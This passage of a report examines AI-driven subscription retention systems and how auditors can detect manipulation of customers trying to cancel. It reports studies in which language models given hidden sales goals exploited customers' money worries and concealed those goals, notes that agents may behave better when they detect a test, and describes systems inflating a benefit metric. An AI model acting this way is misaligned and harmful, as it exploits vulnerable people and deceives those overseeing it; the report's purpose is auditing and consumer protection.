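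| Incentives | UK and EU insurance sellers may not pay staff in ways that conflict with customers' best interests | A ban on paying staff or vendors for each saved cancellation |

The Consumer Duty comes closest to the constrained objective. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) takes it to mean that firms should test AI for fairness, suitability and foreseeable harm wherever it affects pricing, servicing or communications. The law firm also warns that such a flexible standard gives the regulator more room to argue that a firm has broken it. The FCA's rule text (2026) holds a firm to what one could reasonably expect of a prudent firm in the same business, taking account of its customers' needs. If careful lenders began to make only one save offer, a lender that made six might find it harder to argue that it was prudent.

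Looking at each group separately is already good practice in the UK, though it is not mandatory. According to Financial Institutions News, some firms have won approval for tracking the outcomes of vulnerable customers as a separate category, which helps them spot problems sooner. No regulator has yet required a firm to prove that the customers its software retains are better off.

### Would the limits hurt the people they protect?

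Strict limits could deprive poor customers of some useful discounts. If the firm may make only one offer and chooses the £1 plan, a customer who would have turned that down but accepted a free pause will never hear about the pause. The firm could solve this by showing both on the same screen, which would still be one offer. A harder objection is that firms will withdraw discounts altogether once they stop being profitable. Some customers would lose out, but in the money-app example the plain exit alone saves people in distress £600, while the £1 plan saves them only £6 more.

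Bong's model suggests that a firm that tries to reserve its discount for people who need it may exclude some of them. In his example, a lender offers a credit-building programme to applicants who seem likely to benefit, and some improve their credit records just to qualify, for instance by becoming an authorised user of someone else's card. Suppose one group can raise its score by 0.90 in this way and another by only 0.35. A cutoff of 0.90 keeps out everyone whom the programme would harm, but people in the second group need a true benefit of at least 0.55 to get in. Those in the group who would benefit by less are excluded because they can't raise their scores as much as the first group can.

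A £1 plan for customers with low balances would invite similar behaviour, since someone with savings could move them elsewhere the day before cancelling. If the firm then demanded three months of statements, it would deter people who dread paperwork. Offering the plan to everyone avoids both problems, but some customers who don't need it would get it too. PwC's *Scaling customer-facing AI* likewise advises firms to check whether personalisation could unintentionally exclude vulnerable customers.

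People may also resent special treatment. A message that begins "We've noticed you may be struggling" can be humiliating, especially if the customer is managing on a small income. Asthana and Lovegrove, in *Vulnerable customers*, cite an FCA finding that 58% of vulnerable customers don't disclose their circumstances to financial firms. Some are presumably ashamed, and others may think it is none of the firm's business. Yet 44% of vulnerable customers reported a negative experience with a financial firm, compared with 33% of customers generally, so treating everyone identically doesn't serve them well either.

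Most of the limits avoid the problem by applying to everybody. When a distress signal triggers help, the message can state the offer without mentioning the distress, such as "You can pause your payments for free this month." Customers who choose to explain their situation should only have to do it once, which some firms already arrange with "tell-us-once" systems. The firm also should not stop anyone in distress from buying the full £6 service. Erickson similarly argues that fiduciary agents should warn and inform users but leave the decision to them.

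### Benefit is hard to measure and easy to fake

The constrained objective requires an estimate of how much the service is worth to the customers it retains, and even companies with excellent data hesitate to give one. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, argues that higher retention should reflect greater consumer welfare, but avoids precise claims about welfare because different explanations for people's choices would have different implications.

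A retention team has an easier task than Netflix in some respects. It needs to know only whether the average customer who stays because of its efforts gains or loses, not exactly how much. The money app can see the charges that customers pay, and a man who hasn't opened it for six months is getting almost nothing from it. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) defines regret as the loss someone suffers when the option she chose turns out worse than one she gave up. For a customer who stays with the money app, the option she gave up is keeping £6 a month and receiving no warnings.

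The benefit of staying is harder to measure for insurance and therapy, because it may be cover against a flood that never comes, or avoiding a relapse. An insurer can use expected losses instead of last year's claims, but a therapy provider may have no reliable figure for years. Where a firm can't tell whether people gain from staying, it should use the plain exit, because the firm is the one asking them to change their minds. Some people will then miss a message that would have helped them, so short factual notices about losing cover or treatment should be exempt.

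Once a firm measures benefit, its system may learn to inflate the measure. Suppose the money app counts £12 of benefit whenever a customer adds money after a low-balance warning. It can raise its score by sending more warnings, including to people whose wages were due the next morning anyway. The reported benefit then rises without saving customers any money. Retention failed as a measure of value in the same way, and a satisfaction survey could too if the system learned to send it just after a flattering message.

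A retention system is less likely to exaggerate customer benefit when benefit is a constraint rather than the target. A system rewarded for every extra pound of reported benefit always has an incentive to exaggerate. Under a constraint, a higher score gains nothing for a policy that already passes, so the incentive is strongest when a policy falls just short. The firm can reduce this incentive further by keeping the score out of the system's training and having people outside the retention team calculate it. Those people should be most suspicious of a profitable screen that passes by a few pence.

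## How to audit a retention system

Auditors from outside the money app's retention team can start with material the firm already has, including what the system is rewarded for, its past experiments and its conversations with customers. Reviewing this material is inexpensive and helps the auditors decide what to test. They can then test the system with scripted customers, compare real customers with a holdout group, and check months later how the people who stayed and the people who left are doing.

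### The reward and the instructions

Auditors should collect the code that defines a bandit algorithm's reward, the contract clause that sets a vendor's reward, and any bonus scheme for managers. They need all of these because a firm can take retention out of the code and still pay its vendor for each cancellation it prevents. If a language model talks to customers, auditors also need its instructions, every earlier version of them, and the results staff looked at when choosing between versions.

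These records can establish that someone gains when customers give up on cancelling. They can't establish that any customer did give up.

### Experiments the firm dropped

Auditors should look for cases where a company made cancelling easier, then reversed the change because cancellations rose. Cerebral, for example, allegedly removed its cancel button after two weeks because of churn. Suppose the money app tried a one-button exit in March, saw cancellations rise and went back to three screens in April. After that, its staff had good reason to suspect that the screens were stopping people who wanted to leave. There may be an innocent explanation, such as customers tapping the button by accident, but then many of them would have reopened their accounts within a day or two, which the auditors can check.

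A firm may leave embarrassing tests out of the records it gives auditors. If its testing software numbers the experiments, the auditors should ask about any gaps in the numbering.

A bandit's log can serve as an experiment if it records the probability of showing each screen. Suppose the bandit showed the plain exit to a tenth of customers with low balances and to half of everyone else. Among the customers who saw the plain exit and stayed, auditors can count each one with a low balance ten times and each of the others twice. The total estimates how many customers would have stayed if everyone had seen the plain exit. The method fails for any group that the bandit has stopped showing the plain exit to.

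### What conversation logs can prove

Auditors can search the agent's logs for false deadlines and for second pitches after a refusal, and they can measure the time between a request to cancel and its confirmation. They should also count the people who asked to leave and were still paying a month later, because a save rate like Stripe's leaves out people who give up trying to cancel and keep paying. In CPRC's *Subscription trap practices in Australia* (2024), a survey of 1,000 Australians with at least one subscription, 10% said they do this.

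It is harder to tell from a log whether an agent used a customer's money troubles against her. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much a reader can learn from the conversation alone. They had 15 language models play companies' chat assistants, often with a sales goal hidden from the customer. In one scenario, an airline customer who is very short of money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. With no sales goal, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 samples. When instructed to promote the voucher, it cited her shortage of money as a reason to take it.

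The researchers then trained small language models to detect replies that exploited the customer's situation. The best detector was right 83% of the time when it read both the customer's message and the reply, compared with at most 62% for general-purpose models without this training. The detectors did worse with vulnerable customers, for whom accuracy matters most. On replies from open-source models, they missed 15% to 29% of the exploitative replies to these customers, depending on the vulnerability, but 8% to 16% of those to matched customers without it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that comforting someone and pressuring them can take nearly the same words. Human reviewers should therefore read a larger share of the conversations in which customers mention debt.

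Logs are weakest as evidence of what the firm intended. When the assistant had instructions to hide its goal and sound neutral, detectors trained on open selling could barely distinguish pushes caused by the instructions from those the model produced on its own. They scored 53% to 61%, where guessing scores 50%. Two human readers got 56% and 66% of a small sample right. Training the detectors on a mix of instructions, including some to hide the goal, raised the 53% score to 84%, but a firm could hide its goal in a way the detectors hadn't seen. Reading the instructions is much simpler. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could require businesses to register their commercial goals so that auditors could look them up.

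### Counting the steps

A *sludge audit* is a systematic record of the friction someone meets when completing a task. Governments have used it mostly on their own services. The OECD's *Reducing frictions in public services* describes how 16 teams from 14 countries tried a method from New South Wales over five months.

*Dark patterns and sludge audits* (Mills, Whittle and colleagues, 2023) describes audits of 14 online services. One researcher opened and deleted an account with each service in late 2022 and counted the clicks. A second researcher repeated the audit about seven months later. The paper's rule of thumb, the *equal clicks principle*, is that a service should be as easy to leave as to join. Eight of the 14 services failed it in the first audit.

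| Service | Clicks to join and leave, 2022 | Clicks to join and leave, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Spotify | 4 and 19 | 3 and 9 |
| Facebook | 5 and 9 | 5 and 24 |
| eToro (trading) | 5 and 9 | 5 and 9 |
| Trading 212 (trading) | 5 and 4 | 5 and 4 |

The researchers concluded that the two audits broadly agreed, but the two people's click counts for Facebook and Spotify were far apart. The sites may have changed between audits, or the two people may have taken different routes. An auditor should have several people go through the exit process and record each attempt. Click counts also leave out waiting time and wording. For finance, Mills and colleagues think that requiring the same number of clicks to open and close an account may be the wrong standard, because a trading account should perhaps be harder to open than to close.

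Software can do a rougher version of this work cheaply. Mills, Mills and Sunstein (2025), in *ManipulationDetect*, present a browser plug-in that uses a language model to check screenshots for 40 design techniques. They ran 1,052 scans of 60 British commercial websites at about 1.7p each. Two scans of the same page usually produced similar overall risk scores but often listed different techniques. Detection of "creating friction", the technique that matters most on a cancellation screen, was among the least stable. The scans covered the steps leading to a purchase rather than to cancellation, and nobody has yet compared the results with a human auditor's. For now, the tool is better for choosing which firms to examine than for proving what they do.

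### From DarkBench to matched customers

A chatbot has no fixed set of screens to check, so auditors have to talk to it. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built *DarkBench*, an early standard test for dark patterns in language models. They wrote sample prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, had language models generate more, and reviewed the results. The final 660 prompts cover six categories: favouring the developer's brand, user retention, flattery, claiming human qualities, harmful content, and changing the meaning of a text while editing it.

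DarkBench put every prompt once to 14 models, and three of them (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) judged all the replies, including their own. On average, 48% of replies contained the dark pattern being tested. For user retention the average was 77%, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. People also labelled a sample of the conversations, and each judge agreed with their user retention labels in 81% to 88% of cases.

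Kran and colleagues use "user retention" to mean encouraging a sense of friendship. Their prompts came from imaginary users who said they were lonely or had had a bad day and wanted a friend to talk to. None was trying to cancel anything. A warm reply could count against the model, though many people would think it kind. Kran and colleagues couldn't test the private instructions that companies give their chatbots, and they note that shaming people who refuse may be more common in models built to push subscriptions. All 14 models are now obsolete, so the percentages are only of historical interest.

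Later tests are more specific. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (2025) has 401 examples in seven categories of harm, with safe and unsafe replies side by side and labels from experts. The matched customers in Jiang and colleagues' study are closer to what a retention audit needs. Each pair of messages differed in one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" or "Money is not an issue for me right now". The researchers compared the share of exploitative replies, *E*, with and without a sales goal:

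targeting = (*E*<sub>goal, tight</sub> − *E*<sub>no goal, tight</sub>) − (*E*<sub>goal, comfortable</sub> − *E*<sub>no goal, comfortable</sub>)

Suppose the money app's agent pressures 30% of scripted customers who are short of money when it has a retention goal and 6% when it doesn't. For comfortable customers, the figures are 12% and 4%. The goal raises the rate by 24 percentage points for the first group and 8 for the second, so the targeting effect is 16 points. Subtracting the 8 points removes pressure that the agent applies to everyone, which may also be wrong but isn't targeting.

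Of the 15 models, 14 pushed the hidden goal and 12 used the customer's distress or lack of money to do it. Across the nine open-source models, the targeting effect for money worries was 10.4 points when the instructions stated the goal openly and 10.2 points when they also told the model to hide it. By contrast, GPT-5.4-mini used money worries less than their opposite. In one case it advised a customer who was short of money not to buy the seat selection it was supposed to sell. GPT-6.1-sol almost never pushed the goal at all. A firm's choice of model can therefore make a large difference.

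The study covered only single replies to choices between two options, and it involved no real customers. A cancellation can take many turns, so an auditor would do better to have a model play the customer for several exchanges, as De Freitas and colleagues did. Scripted tests measure what an agent says, not whether customers give in. The agent may also detect a test and behave better than usual, so auditors need records of live conversations too.

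### How many customers a holdout group needs

A holdout group measures how many people the system keeps who would otherwise have left, which the other steps can't measure. The money app would randomly send some of the people who try to cancel to the plain exit and the rest through the current retention process. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so the system caused any lasting difference in the percentage who stay.

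The auditors must decide in advance how many customers they need. Two conventions are common. A *5% two-sided test* gives a false alarm, in one direction or the other, one time in twenty when there is no real effect. *80% power* means that the test detects a real effect of the expected size four times in five. If a share *p*₁ stays in one group and *p*₂ in the other, the number needed in each group is approximately

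*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For the three-screen exit among customers in distress, *p*₁ is 0.10 and *p*₂ is 0.35, so *n* = 7.84 × 0.3175 / 0.0625, or about 40. For the £1 offer, *p*₂ is only 0.13, so *n* = 7.84 × 0.2031 / 0.0009, or about 1,770. The last column below assumes that 200 customers in distress and 800 others try to cancel each month, and that half of them go into each group.

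| Compared with the plain exit | Share who stay | Customers needed per group | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three screens, customers in distress | 10% → 35% | 40 | 12 days |
| Three screens, other customers | 10% → 15% | 680 | 7 weeks |
| £1 offer, customers in distress | 10% → 13% | 1,770 | 18 months |
| £1 offer, other customers | 10% → 14% | 1,030 | 11 weeks |

The formula is less accurate for small groups, so a cautious auditor would use about 50 customers instead of 40. The audit would still detect the worst practice in the example within weeks. Showing that the screens affect people in distress *more* than others takes slightly longer, because the auditors must compare two effects. They would need about 73 customers in distress and 290 others per group, or roughly three weeks of cancellations.

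A small test can make a practice look harmless. With 40 customers per group, the auditors would detect a three-point rise only about 7% of the time. A firm that ran such a test could truthfully report "no significant effect", so a report should also give the range of effects the data can't rule out.

### Why averages mislead

Suppose 1,000 customers try to cancel, 200 of them in financial distress, and a new screen frightens some of those 200 into staying but irritates everyone else. Compared with a plain exit screen, 20 more of the distressed customers stay and 20 fewer of the others do. The overall share who stay remains 10%, so the manager concludes that the screen has no effect. Auditors would find the effect only by looking at the two groups separately.

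Auditors should name the customer groups they will check before they see the results. If they tested 20 unrelated groups at the 5% significance level for an effect that didn't exist, they would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The firm could also search through groups until it found one that seemed to benefit.

Measuring harm takes far more customers than measuring retention. The three screens cost the people in distress £600 in total, or an average of £3 for each of the 200 who open the cancellation screen. Bank charges and other costs vary a lot between people. If the standard deviation over three months is £30, the auditors need 2 × 7.84 × 30² / 3², or about 1,570 customers per group, to detect that £3. They could know within a fortnight that the screens were retaining customers in distress and still need 16 months to prove that those customers were worse off. A regulator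 that waited for proof of harm would let the losses continue, so strong evidence that the screens retain customers in distress should be enough to make the firm justify them.

### Months later

The auditors should then find out what happened to everyone in both groups, including those who left. For example, they should check whether people who let their home insurance lapse found other cover, and whether people who left a debt plan have fallen behind on other bills. They can ask those who stayed whether they had meant to, and use the firm's records to see whether they have used the service since.

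The auditors should compare everyone who got the plain exit with everyone who got the other treatment, because comparing stayers with leavers would bring back the selection bias that can make leaving a debt plan look dangerous. Some people won't answer a follow-up survey, so bank or billing records are a useful check.

Amazon's settlement treats a failed cancellation and low use as signs of an unwanted subscription. Under the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2025), members can claim a refund if they started cancelling online but didn't finish, or accepted a save offer by mistake. Some members who rarely used Prime get a refund without making a claim. Auditors could count the same things at any subscription firm, although low use is a poor sign that a customer doesn't want insurance,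 since most people hope never to use it.

### Who audits, and what they can see

A firm's board can see everything, but acting on what it finds may reduce revenue. British financial firms already have to monitor customers' outcomes, so their boards can't reasonably treat auditing as optional. The auditors should report directly to the board, not through the head of retention.

A regulator has less to lose and can demand documents. Mills (2024), in *Deceptive choice architecture and behavioral audits*, proposes audits of this kind to support regulation by broad principles, so they would suit the Consumer Duty. Internal documents can also reveal what staff knew, which a scripted customer could not discover. For example, the FTC quotes an Amazon document that calls leading people into unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer".

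The Amazon case produced a court-appointed supervisor who oversees only refunds. The supervisor serves for two years, has full access to the documents the work requires, and reports to the court every three months for the first 18 months. The order from the US District Court for the Western District of Washington relies on the FTC to oversee the cancellation process. The FTC can demand documents and sworn testimony and can pose as a customer without warning. Amazon must also keep a digital copy of every page of its sign-up and cancellation processes, including any linked content.

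That archive is a good model for other settlements, but they should also require companies to keep the results of their design experiments. The order doesn't expressly require this of Amazon, so the archive may show what customers saw but not why Amazon chose it. Copies of pages would also capture very little of a conversational agent, so an order against the money app should cover the agent's conversations, its instructions and the version of the model behind each reply.

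Outside researchers usually see only what a customer sees. They can count clicks, test the system with scripted customers and collect donated conversations, but they can't create a holdout group or read a vendor's contract. They can, however, publish without the firm's permission, and a regulator with few staff can use their results to decide where to look first.

### Private data, weekly changes and fair holdouts

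Auditors have to know which customers are in distress, but most people don't want strangers looking at their overdrafts. The retention team could send a list of who got which exit to a separate team that holds the financial data, and that team could return only totals. A rough marker of distress is often good enough. With the money app's low-balance flag, the measured effect of the three screens is about 18 points instead of 25, so the auditors would need about 72 customers per group instead of 40.

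Systems that change every week are harder to audit because only about 46 customers in distress try to cancel in a week, or 23 per group, which is too few to judge that week's version. The firm can instead keep a standing holdout group, a random share of customers who always get the plain exit, whatever the retention team is trying. Comparing this group with other customers over a year measures the combined effect of everything the team ran. The result can't identify the harmful version, but dated logs may narrow it down, and the firm can rerun its scripted customers after each change.

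Holdouts raise an ethical problem when the treatment may help. At the money app, the people at risk are those who see the three screens, so a holdout group given a plain exit loses very little. A firm shouldn't withhold a notice that home insurance is about to end, but it can send the notice to everyone and randomise the wording or timing, much as a therapy provider could compare two kinds of follow-up. The auditors then learn which version works better, but not what would have happened without the notice.

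With a smaller holdout, fewer people miss out, but the audit takes longer to produce a result. If only a tenth of customers in distress got the plain exit, detecting a three-point rise would take about 8,900 of them instead of 3,540, or nearly four years. The auditors should also decide in advance when they will look at the results and how much harm would make them stop early, because checking every week until something turns up makes a false alarm much more likely.

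### Matching the evidence to the wrong

| Suspected wrong | Evidence that would establish it | Not enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | The message, plus a record that contradicts it, such as next month's unchanged price after a "last chance" | Complaints that the message was misleading |
| Manipulation by indifference | Test records in which staff or software chose a message only because people stayed | A high save rate |
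| Targeting people in distress | Scripted pairs that get different treatment after one sentence about money, and the same pattern in live records | A high share of distressed people among those who stay |
| Exploitation | A randomised comparison in which people in distress lose and the firm gains, plus records that their distress made the tactic work | Worse finances among stayers than among leavers |
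| Obstruction | Step counts and timings, plus a holdout group in which more people finish cancelling | A long process in which every step prevents a real mistake |
| Emotional pressure | Replies to scripted goodbyes, and similar replies in live logs | A high DarkBench score for friendliness |
| Profit from inertia | A decision to leave unused accounts off a reminder because reminders led to cancellations | Low use |
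| Knowing about the harm and carrying on | Dropped experiments and internal messages, with dates | A reward based on retention |
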